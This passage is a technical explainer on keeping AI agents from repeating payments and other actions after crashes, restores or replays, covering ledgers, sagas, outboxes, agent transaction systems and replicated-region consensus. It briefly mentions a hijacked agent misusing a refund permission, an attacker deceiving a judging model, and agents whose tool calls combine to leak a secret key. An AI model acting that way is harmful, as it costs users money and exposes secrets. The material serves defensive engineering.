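The paper's experiments demonstrate the problem but don't implement or evaluate the solution, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. The researchers acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call and that an attacker could deceive it. For example, it might treat the second of Sam's two $50 payments as a replay of the first. Separate confirmation events would prevent that mistake. Starting a new branch shouldn't create new permission. If the user approved only one transfer, a transfer to a different payee needs another approval.

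*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, replaces the model's judgement with exact rules. In its example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase, and authorises payment to one supplier. It then restores the checkpoint to look at a second supplier. Judging only by the restored state, the agent could request approval again or also pay the second supplier. To prevent this, the system keeps an execution record that the agent can't change. When the restored agent repeats the approval call, the system reuses the existing authorisation. The earlier payment also remains on record, so the system won't authorise a second one.

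Before allowing a restore, their checker lists every way the task could still finish within the rules. It removes any that could rule out a result the user still needs. If none are left, it rejects the restore and gives a proof that no safe way to continue exists. They used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the core of the method.

They also proved that a log of calls and permissions isn't enough by itself. The system must also know which action each call belongs to, because two logs with identical entries can require opposite decisions if their calls belong to different actions. For example, the text of a restored request to "approve purchase 42" doesn't show whether it is a repeat that should use the old approval or a new action that needs its own. In CapLease, the action identity and confirmation event provide such a link between call and action.

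The exact checker needs a complete record, a full set of rules, and a list of the task's possible steps in advance, so it suits a purchasing department better than an assistant with open-ended tasks. It controls what the system authorises but not what the bank does. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews this and other recovery systems for agents and finds that none removes the need to check what outside services have already done.

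A third approach, suggested in *Tracking State Footprints*, is to give a fresh agent the record of completed actions and let it work out how to finish. This is flexible, but a recovering agent can make mistakes other than repeating an action. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examined recorded runs in which an agent continued after a partly completed action. About one in four continuations broke the task's requirements. A third of the harmful recoveries involved deletions or incorrect first-time writes, which a check for duplicates would miss.

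### When the ledger goes back in time

All these methods depend on a record that stays current when the agent returns to an earlier state. But the record is itself stored on a disk, and its administrators may have to restore it from a backup. If the bank backs up its ledger at 12:00, the agent uses z1 at 12:05, and the disk fails at 12:30, the restored ledger will show z1 as unused.

If the accounts are in the same database, restoring it also reverses the transfer, so the two records agree. If the money went to another bank, it stays there after the restore, and z1 can send another $500.

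Zheng, Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 case involving Vault, a HashiCorp product that stores passwords and issues access tokens to programs. A user reported that a single-use token used to create a snapshot of Vault's database reappeared when they restored the snapshot and was then impossible to revoke. Vault had probably copied the database before deleting the token that authorised the copying. According to HashiCorp's documentation, restoring a snapshot overwrites the current state.

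Restoring an old record can also cause new actions. A post in *What is a snapshot*, a discussion on HashiCorp's forum, explains that Vault can manage temporary passwords for other systems. A Vault restored from an older copy has no record of recent renewals, so it may treat a password as expired and delete it while applications are still using it. The post recommends blocking a restored Vault's outgoing network access.

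The same precaution makes sense for a payment ledger. A transfer that finished after the backup may appear in the restored copy as Prepared. The recovery program would then send it again, and if the bank had since deleted the key, it would pay twice. Administrators should therefore keep the recovery program off until they have compared the ledger with the bank's records.

To do any of this, they must first notice that the ledger is old. A monotonic counter, a number that can only go up, makes this automatic. It must be somewhere that the backup doesn't cover, such as a security chip or a separate service. Each use of a permission then takes three steps:

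1. The ledger marks the permission as Prepared and gives the change the next number, say 8,001.
2. The ledger raises the counter to 8,001.
3. The executor sends the transfer.

Whenever the ledger starts, it compares its latest number with the counter:

| Latest number in the ledger | Counter | Explanation | What the ledger does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,001 | 8,001 | The ledger is current | Starts normally |
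| 8,001 | 8,000 | A crash came between steps 1 and 2, before the transfer went out | Raises the counter and starts |
| 7,400 | 8,001 | The ledger is an old copy with 601 changes missing | Refuses all requests |

The ledger should save its new copy before raising the counter. If it raised the counter first and then crashed, a valid copy would look old. The ledger also needs an authentication code that covers both its contents and the counter value, so that nobody can edit an old copy to make it look current.

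Researchers have developed this kind of protection for secure processors. Zheng, Yang and colleagues mention two such systems, Memoir (2011) and ROTE (2017), and object that both assume deterministic programs. That is a good reason not to rely on them to restore an agent, but the objection doesn't apply to a ledger, which is a deterministic program.

The counter adds another write to every payment, although one increase can cover a batch of payments if all of them wait for it. Administrators can tell from the counter that changes are missing, but not what they were. They can recover some of the missing changes by searching the bank's records for the idempotency keys. For the rest, the safest course is to cancel every permission that the old copy shows as unused, and to ask users for a new approval only after checking whether the first payment went through.

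## Transactions and compensation across several tools

One approval can cover several actions. Suppose a customer approves the purchase of a $500 desk from an online shop. The shop's agent must charge the customer's card through a payment company, place an order with a supplier and email a receipt. Idempotency keys can stop each call from taking effect twice, but they don't help if the charge succeeds and the supplier has run out of desks. The shop then has to reverse the charge.

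### What a database transaction guarantees

A database transaction groups several changes so that they succeed or fail together. Engineers summarise its guarantees as ACID:

| Guarantee | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Atomicity | Either all of the changes happen or none of them do |
| Consistency | The changes obey the database's rules, such as a rule against negative stock |
| Isolation | Simultaneous transactions don't interfere with each other |
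| Durability | Once the database commits the changes, they survive a crash |

The shop can mark the customer's permission as used and record the sale in one transaction, but the charge happens in the payment company's own database. If the shop's database rolled back the transaction after the charge, the permission would look unused even though the customer would still have been charged $500.

### Two-phase commit

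Two-phase commit extends a transaction across several databases. It is widely used inside distributed databases, as *Fast Commitment for Geo-Distributed Transactions via Decentralized Co-coordinators* (2023) notes. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe it as a conversation between a coordinator, which makes the decision, and participants, which each hold some of the data. If the shop's database, the payment company and the supplier all took part, the purchase would run like this:

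1. The shop's database gets its changes ready, saves them to disk and tells the coordinator that it is prepared.
2. The coordinator asks the payment company and the supplier to prepare.
3. The payment company sets aside $500 and the supplier sets aside a desk. Each saves this to disk and replies that it is prepared.
4. The coordinator saves its decision to commit and tells all three. If either company had refused or taken too long to answer, the coordinator would have told everyone to abort.

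Two-phase commit takes eight messages with three participants. A participant can abort at any time until it has prepared. After that, it has to wait for the coordinator's decision.

If the coordinator crashes after every participant has prepared, none of them can safely commit or abort. The payment company can't release the $500, because the supplier may already have received a message to commit. It can't take the money either, because the coordinator may have decided to abort. Gray and Lamport solve this by using several coordinators that agree on each decision. With five coordinators, the transaction can continue after two have failed. A participant that crashes can also hold up the others, so *The Computer System Trail* (2026) recommends making each participant a group of replicas.

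The bigger obstacle for agents is that most outside services don't take part in two-phase commit. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomix* that ordinary web services and mail servers don't offer it. A payment company also has good reason not to take part, because a shop's crashed server could then freeze customers' money.

### The transactional outbox

A transactional outbox needs much less cooperation. The shop's database contains a table of messages waiting to go out, and the shop adds the message in the same transaction that reserves the permission:

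```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE slots SET state = 'PREPARED'
  WHERE record_id = :r AND state = 'ISSUED';
-- continue only if exactly one row changed
INSERT INTO outbox (key, destination, body)
  VALUES (:charge_key, 'payment company', :charge_request);
COMMIT;
```

A separate program, the relay, reads the table, sends each message and marks it as sent. If the shop's server crashes before the commit, the permission is still unused and no message exists. If it crashes afterwards, the message is still in the table when the server restarts.

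The relay can also crash after it sends a message but before it marks the message as sent. It will then send the message again, so an outbox is safe only if the receiver honours idempotency keys.

The outbox ensures that a request goes out, but the company receiving it can still refuse it. If the supplier refuses the order after the payment company has accepted the charge, the shop needs a plan for reversing the charge.

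### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed such a plan for long database transactions, which kept other users waiting for the data they had locked. A saga splits the work into short transactions that each commit separately. For each step T, the programmer writes a compensating transaction C that makes up for it. If the third step fails, the system runs:

`T1, T2, C2, C1`

Other users can see the results of T1 before the saga finishes, so a saga does not provide isolation. In return, it avoids holding a lock across several companies, which Reactive Design Patterns' *Saga* describes as resource-intensive and, during some network failures, impossible.

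Here is the desk order as a saga that sends its messages through an outbox. The acknowledgement of the charge goes missing, and then the supplier refuses the order:

1. The customer approves. One database transaction reserves the permission and puts the charge in the outbox with its own key.
2. The relay sends the charge. The payment company takes $500, but its reply gets lost.
3. The relay sends the charge again with the same key and receives the original receipt. One transaction records the payment and puts the supplier's order in the outbox.
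4. The supplier replies that it has no desks left.
5. One transaction records the refusal and puts a refund in the outbox, with a new key that belongs to this refund.
6. The payment company refunds $500, and the relay crashes before marking the refund as sent.
7. The relay restarts and sends the refund again with the same key. The payment company returns the first refund's receipt and moves no more money.
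8. The shop closes the saga and emails the customer to explain. It never puts the purchase receipt in the outbox.

Without a key on the refund, step 7 could refund the customer $1,000 for a $500 charge. A payment company that limits refunds to the original amount would catch this mistake, but it would still accept two refunds of $100 when the shop owed only one. Compensating actions therefore need the same protection against repetition as the actions they reverse.

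The refund doesn't erase the charge. The customer's statement shows both, and the money may take days to come back. In the meantime, the charge could push the card over its limit and cause another payment to fail. The three counts used for CapLease still include one charge among this purchase's effects, even after the refund.

Step 3 matters for the refund as well. If the relay had requested a refund right after the lost reply, and the charge was only delayed, the payment company would have found nothing to refund and rejected the request. The charge would then have gone through without being refunded. The shop has to find out what happened to a step before it tries to compensate for it.

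A refund also moves money, so the agent needs permission to make one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that permission for an action include permission to compensate for it if the conditions that justified it no longer hold. This is reasonable for the desk if the permission covers only refunding the original charge to the card that was charged. A general permission to make refunds would let a hijacked agent send the shop's money to a criminal.

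### Reservation followed by capture

The shop can avoid many refunds on card payments by first asking the payment company to place a $500 hold on the card, which reserves the money without taking it. After the supplier accepts the order, the shop captures the payment. If the supplier refuses, the shop cancels the hold.

The general version of this method is Try-Confirm-Cancel, in which every service offers separate calls to reserve something, confirm the reservation and cancel it. It resembles two-phase commit, but reservations normally expire, so the customer's money isn't held indefinitely if the shop's system crashes. But if the shop is offline until the hold expires, the supplier may have shipped a desk that the shop can no longer charge for.

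Each call still needs a key. A repeated reservation could block another $500 of the customer's credit, even though the shop captures only one payment.

### Transactions for agents

Only 27 of the 435 works examined in *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, provide any rollback mechanism. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), an early attempt at rollback, applies sagas to agents that plan and book trips. Atomix sorts tool calls by whether they can be reversed. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back a task's outside effects until it has checked the whole task. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) adapts the ACID guarantees to agents and builds a data-analysis agent, ACID-Agent, around them. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) decides when it is safe to rewind one part of a task.

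| System | Held back until commit | Undone after a failure | What the tool or its developer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | Nothing, because each booking takes effect at once | Completed bookings, in reverse order | A way to cancel each booking |
| Atomix | Irreversible calls, and changes that the system can store for later | Reversible calls that have already run | A small adapter with the affected resource, a key, the type of effect and, where needed, code to undo or release it |
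| Cordon | Outside actions, and file changes in a private copy | File changes | A description of what the tool reads, changes and sends, and what needs approval |
| ACID-Agent | The results of each stage of analysis, until they pass checks | Files and notes from failed attempts | A workspace where the agent can keep separate versions |
| DART | Nothing | The saved state of one failed subtask | Reviewed restart points, a list of what each subtask uses and produces, and rules about its effects |

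For the desk order, Atomix would charge the card and place the supplier's order immediately, since both can be reversed at some cost. It would hold the receipt email and tell the agent it was queued. Atomix can commit the transaction only once the harness declares it complete and no earlier work on the same resources is still under way. If the supplier refused the order, Atomix would refund the charge and discard the email.

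Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on τ-bench, a benchmark that includes customer-service tasks for a simulated shop. When 30 per cent of tool calls had a fault, agents using Atomix finished 57 per cent of tasks without leaving duplicates or half-finished work. Replaying from a checkpoint did about as well, at 53 per cent, while the six other methods reached 7 per cent or less. In a separate test, 10 per cent of calls took effect but the reply was lost, as in the $500 transfer. Atomix reached 63 per cent, checkpoint replay 57 per cent and the others between 20 and 43 per cent. With only 30 tasks in each test, the gap between Atomix and checkpoint replay could be due to chance.

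The difference was much clearer for emails. The researchers ran 500 trials in which a transaction tried to send an email and then had to abort:

| Method | Emails that went out anyway |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Try-Confirm-Cancel | 0 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool labelled wrongly | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. The saga did badly because it sends first and compensates later, and a sent email cannot be recalled. Try-Confirm-Cancel matched Atomix after the researchers wrote 50 lines of special code for the email tool, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter. The last row shows that the results depend heavily on correct labels, as they did in the tests of CapLease.

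Atomix can't make two irreversible actions happen together. If a transaction holds both a bank transfer and an email, Atomix has to release them one after the other, and the second may fail after the first has gone through. If that happens, Atomix records which action succeeded and leaves the problem to a person. The prototype also runs as a single process, and only small component tests covered its protection against duplicates after a crash.

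### Checking a whole task before release

Holding effects back also lets a system check them in combination. In one of Cordon's examples, an agent investigating a fault reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and posts the summary to a company chat. Each call looks normal by itself, but together they could leak the key. Cordon records which results each later action used, so it can link the message to the logs before the message goes out.

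Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, and it stopped all of them before they caused harm. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 and detected another 5 only after the harm was done. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon looks for, which makes the perfect score less surprising. The workflows involved leaks, unsafe file changes and mass deletions, and none tested whether a payment could happen twice.

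Undoing file changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue correctly in all 15 trials. The average workflow took 31.4 seconds with Cordon when the testers approved every request, compared with 25.6 seconds without it. After a crash, Cordon won't resend a message it may already have sent unless there is evidence that the first attempt failed. For the desk order, this could leave the customer without a receipt, which is better than a second charge but still needs someone to follow up.

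ACID-Agent applies the same idea to an agent's own work. It explores the data, runs an analysis and checks the result. Later stages use only results that pass. On 104 data-analysis tasks, it scored 74.6 per cent, compared with 64.0 per cent for Claude Code running the same model. On one group of tasks, letting failed attempts affect later work lowered its score from 90.0 to 78.3 per cent. Sun and colleagues also want outside actions to be reversible, but these tasks had no payments or messages to reverse, so the results provide little evidence about the desk order.

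### When other work depends on the result

Undoing one step can invalidate another that has already finished. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that checks three calendars and then sends meeting invitations. If one calendar was out of date, the agent could choose another time, but the invitations for the old time would still be in everyone's inbox.

DART does not rewind a subtask if finished work has used its output or if its effects can't safely be reversed. In an audit of 47 recoveries, it allowed 35 and blocked 12, and the researchers judged all 47 decisions correct. In one scheduling test, a restore built on LangGraph's checkpoints failed every time, while DART succeeded by repeating a single step. Restarting the whole task also worked but repeated about 25 steps.

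When DART blocks a rewind, it restarts the whole task. Yang and colleagues describe this as always safe, but restarting the desk order would charge the card again unless the harness had saved the original key, and restarting the calendar task could send everyone a second invitation.

SagaLLM handles dependencies by recording every action and which later actions depend on it. If a flight falls through, it cancels the hotel and train bookings that depend on that flight. Chang and Geng tested it on four planning problems about a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding, not on real bookings, and mostly described the results without measuring them. In one problem, a traffic accident forced a change of plan at 1:00, and the model DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to the airport although the driver had arrived there at 12:40. An agent could lose track of a completed payment in the same way.

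*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes SagaLLM for relying on a language model to choose the compensating action and its inputs. A model could refund the wrong charge or the wrong amount. Ordinary software can avoid this by saving the details needed for a refund as soon as the charge succeeds.

### Which effects can wait and which can be undone

The right method depends on whether an action can wait until the rest of the task is ready, and whether anyone can reverse it afterwards:

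| Effect | Can it wait? | Can the system undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file | Yes, in a private copy | Yes, by restoring the old version |
| Charging a card | Yes, with a hold followed by capture | Partly, with a refund |
| Booking a hotel | Only if the hotel offers reservations that need confirming | Usually, but perhaps for a fee |
| Sending a receipt | Yes | No |
| Transferring money to another person | Yes | Only if the recipient or their bank cooperates |
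| Asking a supplier for a quote by email | No, because the agent needs the answer to continue | No |

An action in the last row can't be part of an all-or-nothing transaction. The best the harness can do is give it a separate approval and tell the user that it will happen even if the purchase later falls through.

The order of the other steps can reduce the damage from a failure. The agent should start with actions it can reverse, then take the one most likely to fail, and finish with irreversible actions that it can safely keep retrying. For the desk, the agent would place a hold on the card, order the desk, capture the payment and then email the receipt. If the email fails, the shop should send it again later rather than cancel the order.

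### What happens to the permission after an abort

When a transaction aborts, the system must also decide whether the agent can use the same permission again. The answer depends on what happened to the charge:

| What happened to the charge | What to do with the permission |
|---|---|
| The shop never sent it, or the payment company confirms that it didn't happen and won't happen later | Return it |
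| Nobody knows yet | Keep it reserved |
| The payment company took the money and later refunded it | Treat it as spent |

*ToolFence* follows the first two rules, because it returns a reserved use only after verifying that the call didn't run. CapLease is stricter. The transitions Xu and colleagues describe include no way back from Prepared to Issued, so if the payment company declined the card, the customer would apparently have to approve the purchase again. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, also commits each use before the tool runs and keeps the attempt on record even if the tool fails.

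A refunded charge should still count as a use of the permission, although this may seem unfair when the customer has no desk. If refunds restored the permission, an agent that kept trying a supplier with no stock could charge and refund the card ten times on one approval. A hold is less serious because no money moves, so the system can reasonably return the permission after a cancelled hold once the payment company confirms that it has released the hold. Without that confirmation, a second attempt could leave $1,000 of the customer's credit tied up.

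An approval that covers several actions needs a separate count of uses for each one. Suppose an agent buys a desk for a customer by charging a card, ordering the desk from a supplier and sending a receipt. CapLease treats it as a failure if one confirmation supports several independent authorisations, so the customer should approve the purchase as a single action with those three parts listed. If the supplier refuses the order and the shop refunds the charge, the agent has used its permission to charge the card but not its permissions to order the desk and send the receipt. The shop should cancel those two permissions, because the agent could otherwise later order a desk that nobody had paid for, or send a receipt for a purchase that never happened.

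## One use across replicated services

Banks run their payment software in several regions so that customers can still pay when one data centre fails. Suppose a bank has two regions, East and West. Each has its own table of used tokens and copies new entries to the other, which takes 80 milliseconds. A queue then delivers the call carrying z1 twice, once to each region:

| Time | East | West |
|---|---|---|
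| 0 ms | Inserts "z1 used" and transfers $500 | |
| 30 ms | | Finds no entry, inserts "z1 used" and transfers $500 |
| 80 ms | | Receives East's entry |
| 110 ms | Receives West's entry | |

Each region checked and marked z1 in one atomic step, but only in its own table. With *n* such regions, one token can work *n* times. A thief with a copy of the token could exploit this by sending it to every region at once.

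Faster copying shortens the risky interval but can't remove it, because a signal in optical fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres. A failed link between the regions can make the interval much longer. If the link is down for ten minutes, an ordinary retry thirty seconds after a timeout can reach the other region and succeed.

### Why picking a winner requires agreement

To prevent this, the regions must agree on which request may use z1, a problem computer scientists call consensus. *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* (Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a problem in which several processes each propose a value, no two may decide on different values, and every process that keeps running must eventually decide. For z1, each region proposes the request it received.

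In 1991 Maurice Herlihy ranked shared objects by consensus number, the largest number of processes that can always reach consensus using objects of that kind and ordinary shared memory. The method they use must be wait-free, which *The Consensus Number of Untraceable Cryptocurrencies* (2026) defines as finishing every operation in a finite number of steps, whatever the other processes do.

| What the processes share | Consensus number |
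|---|---|
| Memory that they can only read and write | 1 |
| A flag that accepts the first caller and refuses all others | 2 |
| A compare-and-swap | No limit |

A single-use token that records only whether it has been used is like a test-and-set flag. With three or more callers, the losers can't tell from the token who won. If the record also stores the winner's attempt identifier, every caller can find out who won, and the record becomes as powerful as a compare-and-swap.

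East and West have only the equivalent of the first row, because each writes to its own table and later reads what the other wrote. Herlihy's argument shows why this isn't enough even for two regions. Suppose a method based on reads and writes always chose one winner:

1. At the start, either region could win. If West is silent, East must accept z1 by itself, and the reverse is also true.
2. There must be a last moment when either could still win. If East takes the next step, East wins, and if West takes it, West wins.
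3. If East's next step is only a read, it changes nothing that West can detect. West then continues as if East had done nothing and chooses itself, although East should have won. The same applies if West's step is a read.
4. If the regions write to different places, the result is the same in either order, so neither can tell who went first.
5. If they write to the same place, the later write erases the earlier one. If West writes second, it can't tell whether East wrote at all.

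Each case contradicts step 2, so no such method exists. A compare-and-swap avoids the problem in step 5 because the later write fails. A database on one machine can provide compare-and-swap easily, but machines in different regions have to implement it by exchanging messages.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one machine may crash, no deterministic method can guarantee that the machines will reach a decision. A machine that doesn't answer may have crashed or may only be slow, and a lost acknowledgement is hard to interpret for the same reason. Practical systems may sometimes take longer than planned to reach a decision, but they never make two conflicting ones. A bad network may therefore delay the $500 transfer, but it won't duplicate it.

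The CAP theorem concerns a network that has split into parts. Eric Brewer proposed it in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved it two years later. While East and West can't communicate, the bank can't both answer every request and behave like a single up-to-date store. If z1 arrives in West, West must either refuse it or risk accepting a token that East has already accepted.

Some databases keep several copies of each record and let their users choose how many copies must answer a request. A post on Aphyr, the blog of the database tester Kyle Kingsbury, describes these settings in Riak. If a program needs an answer from only one copy, the service can continue with all but one of its machines down, but the program may not read the latest data. After a split, both halves of the database keep accepting changes. This may be acceptable for a shopping cart, because the shop can combine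 the two versions later, but it would let z1 work once in each half.

### An asset with one owner

Guerraoui and colleagues proved that digital money doesn't need consensus to stop anyone from spending the same coin twice if each account has only one owner, though many people had assumed it did. The owner decides the order of its own payments, and everybody else only checks that the account had enough money. Other people's payments can add to the balance but can't reduce it, so a payment that the owner could afford when it checked the balance remains affordable. Such an account has a consensus number of 1 in Herlihy's ranking.

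An account that *k* owners share has a consensus number of *k*. To prove that it is at least this powerful, the researchers used a shared account to hold an election. They put 2*k* units in the account, and owner number *p* tries to withdraw 2*k* − *p*. With three owners, the account starts with 6 units:

| Owner | Tries to withdraw | Balance if this owner succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
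| 3 | 3 | 3 |

The two smallest withdrawals add up to 7, so only one owner can succeed, and the remaining balance identifies the winner. Building a shared account therefore also solves consensus for its owners.

A harness that runs one worker and finishes each payment before starting the next is like the sole owner of an account. Two workers with the same approval, or an agent and its helper, are like joint owners and need a way to agree. Only the joint owners have to agree, so a dispute between them need not delay anyone else's payments.

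The bank can't rely on the harness to act correctly as the owner, because an attacker might control it and send conflicting payments to different regions. Guerraoui and colleagues also designed a version for this situation, which replaces consensus with a secure broadcast. The broadcast prevents an owner from getting different machines to accept conflicting payments, and an owner that tries may lose the ability to pay. A bank can get a similar benefit more simply by making one of its own regions the sole owner of each authorisation record.

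### One home region for each authorisation

When the issuer creates the record for the $500 transfer, it can name East as the record's home, and only East may mark a use of it. If z1 arrives in West, West forwards the request to East and waits for the answer. This is safe without a vote between regions because all requests go through the same store.

Requests from East have no extra delay. Requests from West need a 160-millisecond round trip, although the issuer can avoid most of these trips by assigning each token to the region nearest the user. If East fails, nobody can use its tokens, but payments from the other regions continue.

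The difficult step is moving a record to a new home. If West takes over because East has stopped responding, but East is still running and only cut off, the record has two homes and z1 can be accepted at both. The bank must either stop East first or give it a way to detect that it is no longer the record's home. Changing the home needs consensus too, but only once per change rather than once per payment.

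### Majority votes

The bank can also keep five copies of the ledger in five regions and require three of them to approve each use. Any two groups of three must share at least one copy, because there are only five. Once three copies have approved one request, any other group of three includes a copy that will refuse a second. Each copy must save its approval to disk before replying, or it could approve a second request after a restart.

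Reading from three copies and then writing to three isn't enough, because two workers could both finish reading before either began writing, as workers A and B did with a single database. A single round of voting can also leave no winner. If three requests arrive together, the votes may split two, two and one, and z1 would then be unusable although nobody had paid. Protocols such as Paxos and Raft solve this with further rounds of voting or by electing a leader that puts requests in order.

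Majority voting still works with two of the five copies down. Jepsen's *NATS 2.12.1* describes the same rule in a message system, which needs two of three servers, or three of five, to store a new message. In a network split, the side with fewer copies rejects every token. Two regions alone are a poor arrangement because a majority of two is two, so the failure of either region would stop all payments. Adding a small third site that does little more than vote solves this.

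Waiting for votes delays every payment. If a message takes 80 milliseconds to travel between any two of the five regions, the leader needs 160 milliseconds to get its votes. A request that arrives in another region takes 320 milliseconds, because it must first travel to the leader and the answer must travel back. Putting the copies in neighbouring buildings makes voting much faster, but one flood or power cut could then stop them all.

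### Splitting a budget

The issuer can split an approval for ten uses, giving five to East and five to West. Each region uses its own share without contacting the other, so the total can't exceed ten even if the link between them fails.

If East runs out of uses while West has three left, West can send it some. West must subtract them before East adds them, so that a lost message can make some uses unavailable for a while but can't create new ones. The message needs an idempotency key, or East might add the same uses twice. If West is destroyed, the bank can't safely reissue West's unspent share until it knows which payments West made.

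An approval for one use can't be divided in this way. One region would get the single use and the other would get none, which is the same as giving the record a home region, so splitting doesn't help with the $500 transfer.

A region must own its share, not just look up the total. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed the problem with relying on a lookup in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, where they set a small spending allowance for a service that sells AI-generated text and sent it 50 requests at once. Each check found the same unspent allowance, so the service answered all 50 requests, but only 4 payments went through. They recommend moving the maximum amount into a separate holding account before the work starts and refunding whatever is unused afterwards.

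### Accepting first and checking later

A shop without a network connection can't check whether a token has already been used. Electronic cash handles this by making double spending traceable. In a scheme that Chaum, Fiat and Naor published in 1988, a coin contains many pairs of numbers. Either number in a pair looks random, but the two together reveal the spender's identity.

When the customer pays, the shop chooses one number at random from each pair, and the customer reveals it. A customer who spends the coin once stays anonymous. If the customer spends it again, the second shop makes its own random choices, which will almost certainly differ from the first shop's for at least one pair. The bank can then combine both numbers from that pair to identify the customer. With 40 pairs, the chance that all the choices match is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

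The method depends on being able to recover the money or punish the cheat. When an agent repeats a transfer, usually nobody is cheating, and the bank already knows the customer's identity. East and West can simply compare their tables and find that both accepted z1. Late detection helps if the bank can still cancel the second transfer, but not if the recipient has withdrawn the money or if the repeated action was sending an email.

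The bank could also hold each transfer for a second while the regions exchange entries. If both have marked z1, a fixed rule decides which transfer to drop. This prevents duplicates only if entries always arrive within that second, so it fails if the link between the regions breaks.

| Design | Extra delay | What an isolated region does | Most times one approval can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One home region | None at home, 160 ms elsewhere | Accepts only tokens that belong to it | Once |
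| Majority of five | 160 ms at the leader, 320 ms elsewhere | Refuses all tokens | Once |
| Split budget of ten | None while the local share lasts | Spends its own share | Ten times in total |
| Accept and compare later | None | Accepts all tokens | Once in each region |

For the $500 transfer, a home region that copies its ledger by majority vote to nearby buildings seems the best compromise. It is fast for most users and survives the loss of one building, but losing the whole region would still stop some payments.

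### The precedent in web encryption

Designers of web encryption have already worked through this problem, because an attacker can copy and resend the "early data" in a TLS 1.3 client's opening message. In July 2026 the IETF replaced the old standard, RFC 8446, with Rescorla's *RFC 9846*, which makes only minor changes. *RFC 9846* describes three defences.

The simplest defense against replay is a single-use ticket. The server keeps a database of valid tickets and deletes each one when a client uses it. If a ticket isn't in the database, the server ignores the early data and sets up the connection normally. All the servers must share the database, which can be difficult for a large website.

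The server can instead record opening messages and reject any that it has seen before. GnuTLS's *Anti-replay protection* describes how a widely used encryption library does this and lets the administrator set how long to keep the records. The recorded value must come only from parts of the message that the server has verified, because an attacker could change an unverified part to make an old message look new.

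A freshness check limits how many records the server needs. The server estimates when a message should arrive:

`expected arrival = ticket creation time + estimated round trip + ticket age reported by the client`

If the actual time differs too much from the expected time, the server rejects the early data. Rescorla suggests a tolerance of around ten seconds for the public internet. This check isn't sufficient by itself, because a fast attacker might send billions of copies within that time.

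Server groups in different places have the same problem as East and West. In the strongest arrangement that Rescorla describes for recorded messages, one storage zone is responsible for each ticket, and every other zone refuses that ticket's early data. This is the home-region design. In a weaker arrangement, each zone keeps its own records and accepts early data from anyone, so an attacker can replay a message once in every zone. The minimum requirement is weaker still. Each server instance must accept the same early data at most once, so a site with 200 separate instances could meet the requirement and still process a message 200 times.

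Even perfect records cannot prevent one kind of duplicate. Suppose a server processes the early data, but an attacker interferes so that the client receives a rejection from another server. The client sends the data again over the new connection, and the site processes it a second time. The second message is valid and new, like a fresh token issued for an old approval. Rescorla leaves handling such duplicates to the application and requires clients to send early data only if it is safe to repeat. A $500 transfer should therefore wait for the normal connection, and it still needs an idempotency key.

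### Replicas that lose or hide records

A database may promise agreement between its copies and fail to deliver it. Kingsbury's company, Jepsen, tests such promises by killing programs and cutting network links while a database is in use. In *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2* (Kingsbury, 2026), he tested a replicated database whose documentation promised "no lost transactions". He found four problems:

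| Conditions | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| All three machines crashed at about the same time, with the recommended settings | Confirmed changes disappeared |
| Crashes and network splits, with a safer setting | Confirmed changes disappeared, once every few hours of testing |
| No faults | One transaction overwrote another's change without having read it |
| No faults | A new transaction sometimes missed a change that the database had already confirmed |

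One test with the safer setting lost about 19 seconds of changes to four records. If "z1 used" had been among them, z1 would have become valid again. The last problem, stale reads, appeared every few minutes. A server that looked up z1 in a separate step could find it unused after another server had marked it used. Kingsbury's tests added numbers to lists, so they don't show whether the single-step inserts and conditional updates described earlier would also fail. None of the four problems had a fix when he published the report.

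A database can lose confirmed changes even when its software works correctly. Many companies run a main database that confirms each change immediately and copies it to a standby afterwards. If the main machine fails and the standby takes over, the last few changes are missing. If 2,000 tokens are used each second and the standby is 80 milliseconds behind, about 160 used tokens would look new. Restoring a backup causes the same problem on a larger scale. The safest response is to refuse every token issued before the switch, unless the main database waits for the standby's confirmation before accepting each token.

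Moving records between machines is also risky. Suppose the bank assigns each token to a machine by dividing a hash of its identifier by the number of machines and taking the remainder. When the bank adds a fifth machine to its four, most tokens are assigned to a different machine, and used tokens look new unless their records move with them. Jepsen's *RethinkDB 2.2.3 Reconfiguration* (2016) reports a similar failure in a real database. The database had passed earlier tests with a fixed set of machines, but changing the set during a test could lead to stale reads and lost updates. The developers fixed the error in the next releases.

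Many caches delete their oldest or least-used entries when memory runs short, even if those entries are still needed, so a cache can lose the record of a used token when nothing has failed. Replay records need a store that reports an error when it is full. Lan and colleagues delete records automatically after a set time and compare their store to Redlock, a locking method that uses several independent servers. Deleting records by time is safe only if every region has stopped accepting the token by then. If West's clock is 90 seconds slow, West will still accept tokens that have expired by East's clock.

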